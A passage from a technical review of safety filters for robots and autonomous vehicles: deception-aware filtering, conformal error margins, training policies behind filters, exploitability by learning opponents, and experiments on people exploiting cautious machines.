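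Berducci and colleagues therefore promise less safety than an ordinary CBF provides. They train the policy to keep the probability of a collision below a set limit. In their experiments the limit was 0.25 and each episode ended at the first collision, so a policy could crash in a quarter of its episodes and still meet the limit.

In simulated races, a car trained against two opponents finished better than third on average against up to eight. It also raced well against planning methods absent from its training. But none of these opponents had learned to beat it, and a collision rate measured against one group of drivers may not hold against a driver who has studied the car.

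### Inferring what a teammate can see

A robot can also learn about obstacles by watching how a teammate's filter changes the teammate's nominal action. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers teams in which each robot may know of obstacles that the others cannot see. The direction of the change shows where the obstacle is, and the size of the resulting movement shows how far away it is.

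Suppose two robots carry a table and only the rear one can see a pillar straight ahead. Its filter keeps it at least 1 metre from the pillar's centre, using h = D² − 1, where D is the distance to the centre. The filter lets h shrink by at most 20% per step. The rear robot planned to move 0.5 metres but moved only 0.28. Since the filter intervened, h must have shrunk by exactly 20%, so the front robot can solve

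(D − 0.28)² − 1 = 0.8 (D² − 1)

and finds that the pillar was 3 metres from the rear robot at the start of the step.

The front robot updates its list of obstacles, and its own filter then steers it around the pillar. To keep the team safe before that update, only one robot at a time acts on what it alone knows. That robot stays far enough from obstacles that its teammates, at their fixed distance from it, are safe too. In 100 simulated runs with two robots, the team averaged 0.1 collisions and discovered 90% of the obstacles, with no false ones. With a plain distance limit in place of the CBF, the team averaged 5.6 collisions and discovered 19%, mainly because the robot that knew about an obstacle reacted too late to warn the other.

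The method depends on cooperation because the front robot must know what the rear robot had planned, how the rear robot's filter works and whose turn it is to act on private knowledge. If the rear robot moved 0.28 metres when there was no pillar, the front robot would calculate the same pillar position as if there were one and steer around an empty spot. Nguyen and colleagues found no false obstacles, but none of their robots tried to create any.

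### Error margins from past data

Many filters rely on a neural network to predict where people will go. Conformal prediction turns the network's past errors into a safety margin, without requiring any knowledge of how the network works. The designer records n earlier encounters, measures the prediction error in each and sorts the errors by size. For a permitted failure rate δ, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

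k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 encounters and a failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.6 metres, the robot keeps an extra 0.6 metres away from each predicted position. The error in the next encounter then has at least a 95% chance of being within the margin, provided that the encounters are exchangeable, so that the new one is no more likely than any of the old ones to have the largest error.

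People who change their behaviour can break that condition. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility, social norms and how agents influence one another as possible causes of a mismatch between old data and new encounters. Robust versions of conformal prediction widen the margin to cover a stated amount of change, but an opponent that is still learning may change by more than that amount.

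Another approach keeps correcting the margin during operation. Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, add a number λ to the CBF condition. At regular intervals, the robot compares its neighbours' predicted and actual paths, calculates a loss from the effect of the error on the CBF condition, and updates λ:

λ_new = λ + η(ε − loss)

Here ε is the target average loss and η sets how fast λ adjusts. Losses above the target lower λ, which makes the filter stricter, and losses below the target raise λ.

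The theory behind this update bounds the average loss over time for any sequence of events, including one chosen by an adversary. It requires only that some setting of the filter is strict enough to keep the loss low. The bound gives weak protection against deception because it limits only the average. If losses range from 0 to 1, an average of 0.01 over 1,000 intervals allows ten intervals with the maximum loss, and an opponent can cause all ten in one encounter. Huriot and Sibai tested their filter on recorded scenes of pedestrians, who could not react to the simulated robot.

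### How the robot changes its own data

Even without deception, a robot can invalidate its error margins by using them. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The margin affects how the robot drives, people react to its driving, and their reactions determine how large the margin needs to be. Recording new data and updating the margin does not solve the problem, because the new margin changes the robot's driving again. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this effect endogenous distribution shift because it comes from inside the system.

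Suppose people become less predictable around a robot that gives them more room, so that the margin needed for 95% coverage is 0.4 metres plus half the current margin. A robot using 0.6 metres then needs 0.7. At 0.7 it needs 0.75, and after repeated corrections it settles at 0.8. If each extra metre of margin instead raised the margin needed by 1.2 metres, no margin would be large enough.

Binny repeats the cycle of driving, measuring and adjusting, and derives conditions under which the cycle converges. In simulations with two and three agents, this improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* also updates the robot's policy in steps and uses robust conformal prediction to account for the shift that each update causes.

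Both methods deal with people whose behaviour depends on the robot's current policy. If people also learn, their behaviour can keep changing after the robot's policy has settled, so a margin that was once correct may become wrong.

### Deception as part of the game

The *Deception Game* includes the robot's learning in the safety calculation. In its main example, a pedestrian can move in either direction, while a Segway rider is faster but can move in only one. The car keeps a belief b, the probability of each type, and updates it after every observation. Hu and colleagues combine b with the physical state x into a joint state z = (x, b).

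They then limit what the other agent may do by what the car believes. Under their inference hypothesis, the agent's next action must be possible for at least one type to which the car gives a probability of ε or more. The set of actions the car must allow for is therefore

D(z) = all actions possible for any type θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

The filter excludes a type only while its probability is below the threshold ε. If ε is zero, the filter never excludes a type, so it is an ordinary worst-case filter.

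The value of a state follows from a modified Isaacs equation. Leaving out sensor noise and other disturbances, it is

V(z) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max_u min_{d ∈ D(z)} V( F(z, u, d) ) } }

As before, g(x) is negative in failure states. The new term ℓ(x) is at least zero once the car has reached its target. F gives the next physical state and the next belief, and the opponent's options D(z) now depend on the belief.

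Because F updates the belief, the calculation covers moves that do no harm now but mislead the car, making a later attack possible. Suppose a Segway rider imitates a pedestrian. The car starts with even odds, and each observation is twice as likely from a pedestrian as from a rider. The probability of a rider falls from 0.5 to 0.33, then 0.2, then 0.11. With a threshold of 0.2, the car stops allowing for a Segway's speed after the third observation.

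A simpler filter would now plan as if the person were certain to remain a pedestrian. The *Deception Game* also considers that the rider might make an ambiguous move, which raises the probability back to 0.2, and then accelerate. The car keeps enough distance to respond to that sequence. It doesn't need enough distance to respond to a rider who accelerates while the probability is still 0.11, because the inference hypothesis rules this out.

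The car can also act to expose a deception. In one simulation, the person alternated between moving like a pedestrian and like a Segway rider. The car turned left, and the person's response showed that they were a pedestrian. Since a pedestrian could not move back fast enough to cut the car off, the car turned right and passed in front of them.

Hu and colleagues prove that a car starting in a state where V(z) is at least zero can reach its target without a failure, as long as the other agent never violates the inference hypothesis.

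### Tests against permitted and forbidden deception

In the simplest test, the joint state had five variables, few enough to solve the equation accurately on a grid. Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with random starting positions, initial beliefs and types, and compared four policies. The first planned only for the most likely type. The second, a contingency policy, ignored types currently below the threshold and guarded against the rest, without considering how its belief might change. The other two were the worst-case policy and the *Deception Game*, with a threshold of 0.2. In a second set of trials, the opponent could break the hypothesis by taking actions that belonged to types with a probability as low as 0.05.

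| Policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Mean time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.2 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Worst case | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| *Deception Game* | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

While the hypothesis held, the *Deception Game* was as safe as the worst-case policy and took about a quarter less time. When the opponent violated the hypothesis, the *Deception Game* failed about as often as the contingency policy, which does not account for deception. The difference was four failures in 1,000 trials, too few to show an advantage.

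A larger test had 18 variables and nine possible destinations for the person. Hu and colleagues could not solve this version exactly, so they trained neural networks to approximate the solution. They also trained an adversary to cause failures and ran it both with and without the limits that the hypothesis imposes. A third opponent walked or rode toward a destination, with some randomness. The table shows the failure rates in 1,000 trials for each combination.

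| Policy | Adversary within the hypothesis | Adversary free to break it | Person heading for a destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely type | 40.7% | 62.5% | 10.3% |
| Contingency | 31.2% | 51.3% | 6% |
| Worst case | 22.3% | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| *Deception Game* | 5.7% | 36.4% | 0.5% |

Accounting for deception protects the car only against deception that its belief model allows. The *Deception Game*'s failure rate rose more than sixfold when the adversary no longer had to act within that model. The worst-case policy was much safer against that adversary, but it failed or ran out of time in 84.4% of the trials. Around the person who was not trying to cause trouble, the *Deception Game* had the fewest failures and finished 99.3% of the time.

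The choice of threshold matters for the same reason. Hu and colleagues suggest setting it by testing the car's inference on a large dataset, which would show how often people have surprised it. Someone who has since learned how the car forms its beliefs could surprise it far more often than people did in that dataset.

### Whether later work removes the assumption

Hu and colleagues also combined their method with a neural network that predicts traffic, which raised the number of variables to 200. They examined only one intersection in detail and acknowledge that solutions approximated by training have no safety guarantee. Hu's 2026 follow-up addresses the lack of a guarantee with learned filters that can be verified. Verification can show that a filter is safe if its assumptions hold, but another agent can still violate those assumptions.

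A designer cannot drop the hypothesis entirely and keep the extra freedom it gives. A perfect worst-case filter already permits every action that keeps the car inside Ω*, the largest set of states in which it can stay safe whatever the other agent does. A filter that relies on beliefs can permit more only by letting the car leave Ω*. From any state outside Ω*, some sequence of moves within the other agent's physical limits leads to a failure, so the car is safe only if the other agent does not make those moves.

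A filter could check for actions that the hypothesis rules out and assume worst-case behavior as soon as it detects one. But by then the car may already be in a state where even the best response cannot guarantee safety.

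## Can a learning opponent profit from a robot's filter?

An opponent can profit from a filter without deceiving it. If a robot always brakes in time, an opponent can learn by trial and error that cutting in front of it carries no penalty. The robot's own policy also adapts to the filter during training, and what the policy learns affects how easy the robot is to beat.

### What a policy learns behind a filter

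Engineers often leave the filter on during training because an untrained policy would otherwise crash frequently. Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, trained a simulated ship to follow a route past obstacles. The ship crashed in about 40% of episodes early in training without a filter, and never crashed with one. But without crashes, a policy never receives the penalty for crashing and so can't learn from it.

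To find out what the ship had learned, Vaaler and colleagues trained it with the filter on and then tested it with the filter off in 100 random scenes with stationary obstacles. They also varied two other penalties, one that grows with the size of the filter's correction and one that grows as the ship gets closer to an obstacle.

| Penalty during training | Episodes without a collision, filter off |
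|---|---|
| Neither | 23% |
| Filter corrections | 94% |
| Closeness to obstacles | 99% |
| Both | 99% |

Xu and colleagues also penalised corrections when they fine-tuned driving policies with their filter on. After fine-tuning, the policies' collision rate with the filter off fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. With the filter on, the share of their actions that it changed fell from 13.7% to 6.1%.

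Without such a penalty, the reward doesn't distinguish a slightly unsafe proposal from a very unsafe one. Suppose the two robots on a line may each approach at up to 1 metre per second. If robot A proposes 1.2, 2 or 5 metres per second, the filter reduces each proposal to 1, and A earns the same reward every time. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A may end up proposing 5 metres per second, which does no harm unless someone removes the filter.

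### Training with a filter and running without it

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses a central filter during training and then removes it to save computation. The number of constraints the filter must satisfy grows with the square of the team's size. With 20 robots, the filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 for each robot's trained policy.

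Their method addresses two problems with training a policy behind a filter. Because of action aliasing, many learning algorithms give unsafe proposals credit for the safe results of the filter's corrections. The method therefore trains the policy only on the actions the robots carried out. The training data also contain few near-collisions, because the filter prevents them. The researchers create these situations artificially by placing simulated robots close to obstacles or to one another and moving them closer. They then compute the filter's response and train the policy to copy it, a step they call distillation. Training stays free of collisions because the robots never carry out the policy's unfiltered actions.

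Gadipudi and colleagues tested each part of the method by leaving it out. They trained all the policies with three robots and four obstacles, and the table shows how often episodes without the filter ended in a collision.

| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm (soft actor-critic) | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
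| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% |
| Executed actions and distillation | 0% | 7.0% |

Most of the safety comes from distillation. Adding learning from rewards raised the share of robots that reached their goals in the larger team from 92.6% to 99.6%, but it also led to more collisions. Across all the training scenes, with one or three robots, policies given only observations of their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. In tests with up to five small drones, 17 of 18 flights finished without contact.

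The researchers also prove a bound for robots that control their velocity directly. If the robots start in the safe set and the trained policy never lets h fall more than ν faster than the CBF condition allows, then h never drops below −ν/α, where α is the gain. Small errors therefore do not build up over time. With a gain of 1 per second and a spare margin of 0.1 metres, the robots cannot collide as long as ν stays below 0.1 metres per second.

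This bound covers the combined movement of all the robots, so it assumes that they all run suitable policies. An outsider driving at a robot could exceed the limit by itself, and no separate filter would then correct the robot's response. Removing the filter does not make the robot less predictable, because the policy has learned to brake and swerve much as the filter would. An opponent could therefore exploit it in the same way.

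### Aggressive and yielding roles

Agents can learn to take advantage of one another's caution even without a filter. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two agents to cross a grid laid out the same for both. Each earned a reward for reaching the opposite side, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step it took. One agent learned to go straight and the other learned to wait or step aside, whereas ORCA robots share the work of avoiding each other.

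This arrangement is stable because of the payoffs. Suppose going straight without a crash is worth 10, avoiding the other agent is worth 8, and a crash is worth −100.

| | B goes straight | B avoids |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes straight** | A −100, B −100 | A 10, B 8 |
| **A avoids** | A 8, B 10 | A 8, B 8 |

If either agent goes straight, the other does best by avoiding it. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Reddi and Vinnicombe found that the agent that happened to reach the reward first became the aggressive one.

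If A has a filter that always avoids a crash, B can no longer lose 100, because A will give way even if its own policy proposes going straight. Whatever A proposes, B earns 10 by going straight and 8 by avoiding, so B will learn to go straight. The filter therefore makes A the agent that yields, even though its safety guarantee still holds.

Drone races show both the benefit and the risk of never yielding, which works best when the other drones yield. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared several kinds of policy in 64,000 simulated races with four drones each. Policies that had trained alone and could not see their opponents won the largest share of first places, but they also crashed most and failed to finish most of their races. When four copies of such a policy raced one another, they had an 85%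 chance of colliding at the first gate.

Geles and colleagues also found that roles learned with one set of partners may not work with another. Drones that trained together learned compatible racing lines and almost never collided. But when each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. Training against a varied and changing set of opponents raised the average to about 90%.

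In the roundabout simulations by Xu and colleagues, filtered cars learned to enter through much smaller gaps than people do. They had an even chance of entering ahead of a car 1.39 seconds away, while human drivers gave way unless the other car was at least 3.89 seconds away. In one case, the car already on the roundabout had to brake from 8.8 metres per second to about 3. The filter allows this because it prevents collisions but doesn't enforce right of way. The policies may have learned to accept small gaps because they practised among cars whose filters prevented crashes, but the cars also shared information about their routes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Unlike in a contest, the group as a whole gained, because the median journey became shorter.

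### An equilibrium between filtered players

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a single robot loses no long-run performance by training behind a perfect filter, which blocks only unsafe actions, if it keeps the same filter during operation. But the proof assumes that the environment follows the same rules throughout, and an opponent that keeps learning breaks this assumption.

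Wu and colleagues extend the result to a zero-sum contest between two players. Write J(π, π′) for player 1's expected total reward when player 1 uses policy π and player 2 uses π′, with later rewards counting for less. The value V\* is the most that player 1 can secure against every opponent. The exploitability of π is then

V\* − min over π′ of J(π, π′)

For player 2, the signs are reversed. At a Nash equilibrium, both players' exploitability is zero.

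The theorem concerns a filtered game, in which each player's proposals pass through its own perfect filter. Play starts in a state from which both players can stay safe. If two policies form an equilibrium of the filtered game, then the actions that come out of the filters form an equilibrium of the original game, provided that both players must use safe policies. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a player could do better in the original game by switching to some other safe policy.
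2. A perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged. The player could therefore propose the same actions in the filtered game and make the same gain.
3. But no player can gain by switching at an equilibrium of the filtered game, so no such policy exists.

The filters therefore put neither player at a disadvantage against another safe player. But a policy counts as safe here only if each of its actions keeps the player safe whatever the opponent does. This rules out any move that relies on the other robot to brake, which is how an opponent would exploit a filter.

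Suppose robots A and B reach a doorway that only one can pass through, and the first one through wins. If both wait, each is equally likely to win later. If both go, they collide, and the rules blame each of them equally often. A's expected payoffs are:

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0 | −1 |
| **A goes** | +1 | 0 |

Without restrictions, A can guarantee itself 0 by going, so the value of the game is 0. Under a worst-case filter, neither robot may go, because the other might go too. If both have filters, both wait, and neither can gain by switching to another safe policy. The theorem holds, and A's exploitability is 0 in this restricted game.

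If B has no filter, it can learn that A always waits. B then goes and wins every time, and no one is ever unsafe. A's payoff is −1, so its exploitability in the unrestricted game is 1, even though its filter is perfect. A could remove this weakness only by always going, which its filter forbids.

### The touchdown game

Wu and colleagues tested their approach in a game between two four-legged robots on a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide. The robots start at opposite ends, and the first to reach the other's line wins. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or is to blame for a collision.

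Wu and colleagues first trained the filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with the filter in place. In 35% of the simulations, the policy played against earlier versions of itself, preferably ones it beat about half the time. The policy received no extra penalty when the filter intervened, but it learned from the results, since a robot that keeps triggering its filter is slower to reach the line. Feints and sudden stops and turns emerged earlier than in training without a filter. Wu and colleagues suggest that the filter let the policy practise tactics instead of having to learn about safety from falls.

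The comparison included four other ways to train for safety. One ended the episode at a violation, and another subtracted a fixed penalty. The other two limited the expected number of violations, one with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and one with a penalty that adapted during training. The researchers tested each of the four with and without the same filter at deployment. Policies from five training runs of each method played against those of every other method.

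| Training method | Safe episodes, no filter | Safe episodes, filter added | Games won, no filter | Games won, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode | 84.2% | 87.6% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 75.9% | 89.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| CPO | 65.3% | 84.3% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| Adaptive penalty | 69.1% | 91.5% | 37.2% | 44.6% |

The policy trained with the filter won 76.5% of its games, and 90.0% of its episodes were safe. Adding the filter only at deployment raised the other methods' safe rates by up to 22.4 percentage points, in some cases to about 90%, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. Those policies had not trained with the filter, so they kept proposing actions that it had to correct.

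The filter did more harm in a second version of the game, where one robot attacks and the other defends. Adding it at deployment lowered the win rates of three of the four methods by 9.8 to 22.1 points. The method that ended the episode at a violation had the largest drop, from 68.1% to 46.0%, and its safe rate did not improve. Results for this method varied widely between training runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The policy trained behind the filter won 77.5% of its games in this version.

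In the first version, Wu and colleagues estimated each policy's exploitability by calculating the net win rate (the share of games won minus the share lost) of its strongest opponent in the tournament. This rate averaged 0.11 against the policy trained behind the filter and was between 0.54 and 0.75 against the other methods, with or without a filter.

The robot then played the attack-and-defence game against a person, with ten trials in each role. It succeeded in 70% of trials in both roles, and was safe in 80% as attacker and 90% as defender. The best alternative, ending the episode at a violation, succeeded in 50% as attacker and 60% as defender. Seven successes in ten trials are consistent with a true rate from 35% to 93% at the 95% confidence level, so ten trials per role are too few to tell which method is better. A safe rate can also be misleading by itself. The robot trained with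 CPO was safe in all ten trials as defender, but it crossed the field passively and never stopped the person from scoring.

Another way to make a filter and a task work together is to build the task into the filter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, describe a racing car that could stay safe by remaining behind its opponent. Their filter instead keeps the car in states from which it can still overtake safely and then hold the lead, whatever the opponent does within the assumed limits. They also tested the method on a four-legged robot that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. In simulation, a filter that only prevented failures left the robot's hind legs on the starting side. With the new filter, the robot crossed and landed safely in simulation and on hardware. But the guarantee applies only in states from which the robot can force a win, and in an even race neither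 car starts in such a state.

### What a 90% safe rate says about the theorem

A 90% safe rate means that the filter in the touchdown game was not perfect, so the theorem does not apply to these robots. The proof assumes that the filter blocks every unsafe action and permits every safe one, and a learned filter can fail at either. If it permits an unsafe action, an opponent may learn to steer the robot into a fall or a collision. If it blocks a safe action, the robot loses a move that might have won the game, and step 2 of the proof fails. The safe rate measures only the unsafe actions that led to a violation, so a filter could reach 100% by blocking almost everything, which would make its robot easy to beat.

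As a rough estimate, if a robot in an even match loses 10% of its games through violations and the rest stay even, its average payoff falls by 0.1. This is close to the 0.11 that Wu and colleagues measured against the strongest opponent, but violations may not have caused those losses. The 90% figure is an average over all opponents and includes collisions that were the opponent's fault.

### How well a fixed pool of opponents measures exploitability

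The figure of 0.11 is only a lower bound on exploitability, because it comes from the best opponent in one tournament rather than the best possible opponent. The tournament included robots without filters, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that their policy resists even reckless opponents. But those robots had trained in games without filters, so they had no chance to learn that an opponent would reliably brake for them. They were therefore much less likely to beat the filtered robot than opponents that had learned to exploit its braking.

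In a large game, nobody can calculate the best opponent exactly, because that would require searching every way the game could go. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead fix the policy under test and train a new opponent to beat it. Opponents trained this way learned to exploit even an agent trained with AlphaZero, the algorithm known for its strength at chess and Go. According to *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), such an opponent gives only a lower bound on how much the policy can be exploited, since training may not find the best opponent. But this bound is usually more informative than one from opponents that never practised against the policy.

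Dedicated training can expose weaknesses that ordinary play does not. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained an adversary against one fixed Go program, using the equivalent of 409 days on one graphics processor. The adversary reached a high win rate even when the program searched deeply enough to play at near-superhuman strength.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example closer to collision avoidance. A policy scored 240 in a cooperative game when it played with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with a specially trained partner. The policy relied on the two agents always passing each other clockwise. The partner exploited this, and each agent waited for the other to move aside, so neither made progress. The training method rules out self-sabotage, so the partner could not lower the score by simply refusing to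 play.

Testing against one trained adversary may not be enough, however. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports tests of six defended policies against 432 attackers, each trained with different settings. The settings that produced the strongest attacker against one defence often failed against another. If a few attackers do little damage, the reason may therefore be only that their training settings were unsuitable.

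For the touchdown robot, a stricter test would freeze the policy and its filter and train many unfiltered opponents against them. Rewarding some opponents for causing violations would test the filter's validity, while rewarding others for winning would test how far they can exploit the robot. An opponent rewarded for winning might learn to run straight at the robot and turn away only if the robot failed to brake. The human trials came closest to this test, because a person can change tactics between trials, but ten trials in each role give a person little time to learn how the robot reacts.

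## How do people change their behaviour around safety filters?

People can change their behaviour as soon as someone tells them what a safety filter does, whereas an opponent that learns by trial and error may need thousands of games to discover that a robot always brakes. Laboratory experiments have measured such changes in people directly, but the evidence from real streets is harder to interpret.

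### How automatic steering changes a game of chicken

In a game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other on a single-lane road. Each would rather go straight, but if both do, they crash. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, studied how driver-assistance systems affect this game. In their payoff table, b is the benefit of driving the whole road without obstruction, and c is the cost of swerving off it. Automatic steering works like a last-moment safety filter. If neither driver gives way, it swerves both cars just before they crash, at a cost of c\* to each driver. With b = 10, c = 4 and c\* = 3, driver A's payoffs are:

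| | B goes straight | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes straight, manual steering** | 0 | 10 |
| **A goes straight, automatic steering** | 7 | 10 |
| **A swerves** | 6 | 6 |

With manual steering, each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other, like Reddi and Vinnicombe's grid-crossing agents. With automatic steering, a driver gets 7 or 10 by going straight but only 6 by swerving, so both go straight and each gets 7. If they took turns giving way, each would get 10 in one round and 6 in the next, an average of 8.

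Shirado and colleagues call the new game a prisoner's dilemma, but this example doesn't fit the standard definition, in which two players who both act selfishly end up worse off than two who both cooperate. Here, drivers get 7 each if both go straight and 6 each if both swerve. Both going straight is worse only than taking turns, which gives each driver an average of b − c/2, and only if c\* is more than half of c. If an automatic swerve lowered a driver's payoff by 1 instead of 3, both drivers would get 9 in every round by going straight, and taking turns would make them worse off.

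### Three hundred people driving robot cars

Shirado and colleagues recruited 300 people online and formed 150 pairs. Each person drove a small robot car remotely along a model road, using the view from its camera, and met the same partner in ten rounds. Players could earn up to $1.50 per round. The amount fell steadily until they reached the end of the road, and they earned nothing if they crashed. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%.

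Some cars had only a warning, while others braked automatically, steered automatically or did both. Both players in a pair had the same system and knew it. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Each condition had 15 pairs.

| Assistance | One driver gave way, no messaging | Pairs took turns, no messaging | Pairs took turns, with messaging |
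|---|---|---|---|
| None (manual) | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both systems | Similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking slowed the cars, which gave players time to work out who should go first. With automatic steering, players approached each other faster, and without messaging they relied on the machine to swerve 88.3% of the time. Players sent at least one message 42.3% of the time when driving manually but 15.3% of the time with automatic steering, and they had often passed the other car before its driver could see the message.

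When players drove manually without messaging, 10.7% of rounds ended in a crash. Automatic steering made crashes significantly rarer but did not eliminate them, because a player could still steer back onto the road and hit the other car from the side. Automatic braking alone did not significantly change the crash rate.

Players with automatic steering also earned more. With messaging, they averaged 65 cents per round, compared with 56 cents under manual driving. They even earned more than the pairs that took turns. In terms of the payoff table, this suggests that an automatic swerve cost less than half as much as giving way, so these players lost no money when turn-taking disappeared.

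The results for cars with both systems are better evidence of a loss. These cars braked before swerving, so an automatic swerve gave a lower payoff than a manual one. If c\* were 5 in the example, the payoff for both going straight would be 5, less than the 6 for swerving, and taking turns would again be best. But these pairs rarely took turns, even when they could send messages.

In a supplementary test, the researchers switched automatic steering on or off after the fifth round and told the players. Players soon stopped giving way when it was switched on. After it was switched off, players could crash head-on, but one-sided yielding did not rise significantly in the remaining five rounds. Only 15 pairs played in the switched-off condition, so the test could have missed a modest recovery in yielding, and five rounds are too few to show whether the habit of not giving way fades.

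Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, ran a follow-up with 120 pairs of people, some driving robot cars and others virtual ones. Pairs with robot cars had fewer conflicts and took turns more often, helped by messaging. Automatic steering again reduced turn-taking, and the robot cars had a smaller advantage when it was on.

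### Are people less considerate toward machines?

In both driving experiments, the two players had the same protection, so neither could exploit a filter that only the other had. A driver who meets a driverless taxi might be able to, because only the taxi has a filter. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people take advantage of cooperative machines more than of cooperative people. In nine online experiments, participants played economic games for money against either a person or an artificial agent.

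In their version of chicken, two players who both gave way earned 70 points each. If only one gave way, that player earned 20 and the other 100, and if neither did, both got nothing. In the trust game, the second player learned that the first had cooperated and could then either split the gains evenly or take everything. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with the earlier American ones. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

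| Game | US, with a person | US, with a machine | Japan, with a person | Japan, with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | Not tested | Not tested |

The American participants trusted machines about as much as people. In chicken, 70% expected a machine to cooperate and 67% expected a person to. But they were more willing to take advantage of a machine they expected to cooperate than of a person. The stag hunt supports this explanation. In that game, a player who betrays a cooperative partner also loses points, and the Americans treated machines and people about the same.

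The effect was modest in chicken, the closest of these games to traffic. More than half of the participants gave way to the machine, although LMU Munich's press release about the study, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), says a human driver would give way to another person but not to a self-driving car. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust and chicken games with different descriptions of the machine, people still exploited it in the trust game, but the effect in chicken was weaker. The researchers suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic may have made people more cautious and cooperative in general.

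In Japan, neither difference between people and machines was statistically significant. A small effect is still possible, since second players in the trust game cooperated somewhat less with machines. Participants who had exploited a machine rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6.

The machines in these games cooperated only as often as people had, and each participant played once. A car that always brakes is more predictable, and a commuter may meet it every day, so these experiments could underestimate how much people exploit such cars on the road. They could also overestimate it, because a participant who misjudged the machine lost only a dollar or two, while someone who misjudges a car could be hurt.

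### Pedestrians and cautious cars

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game of chicken to crosswalks. Pedestrians often let cars go first even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is neither, and it obeys the law, so a pedestrian can step out and expect it to stop.

Suppose that crossing first saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and that the pedestrian would accept a delay of 10 million seconds, about four months, to avoid being hit. Crossing first is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in a million. A pedestrian might believe the chance is that low for a self-driving car but not for an unknown human driver.

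Millard-Ball predicts that pedestrians and cyclists would slow self-driving cars down in dense city centres, and that some trips would shift to walking and cycling. Planners could respond with fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement, or with streets designed for pedestrians. Self-driving cars might also cut in front of one another, since the other cars would reliably brake.

These predictions come from a model and depend on its assumptions. Pedestrians have to be able to tell which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out. The car also needs enough distance to stop, so a pedestrian who trusts it but steps out too close may be hit even if its filter works as designed.

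Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a vehicle that did not always yield. Every half second, if it was on course to meet a pedestrian, it randomly chose full or half speed. The probabilities came from a model called Sequential Chicken, in which both sides become more likely to yield as they get closer but are never certain to. For safety, the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps. An operator on board could stop the vehicle immediately.

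Each of the 27 participants crossed 20 times. There were three emergency stops, and the participants involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that protection. This is a small but direct example of people exploiting a safety override, although the override was a person holding a switch rather than an automatic filter.

Pedestrians went first in 57% of the recorded situations where they and the vehicle were on course to meet. But the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close, so this figure is weak evidence of how often pedestrians would go first on a street. Participants behaved as if a collision were only as bad as a 3-second delay. Soni and Fox suggest that this was because the vehicle was slow, the operator could intervene, and the model's definition of a collision included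 coming uncomfortably close. They did not test a vehicle that always yields, so their results don't show whether the risk of the vehicle not yielding made people more careful.

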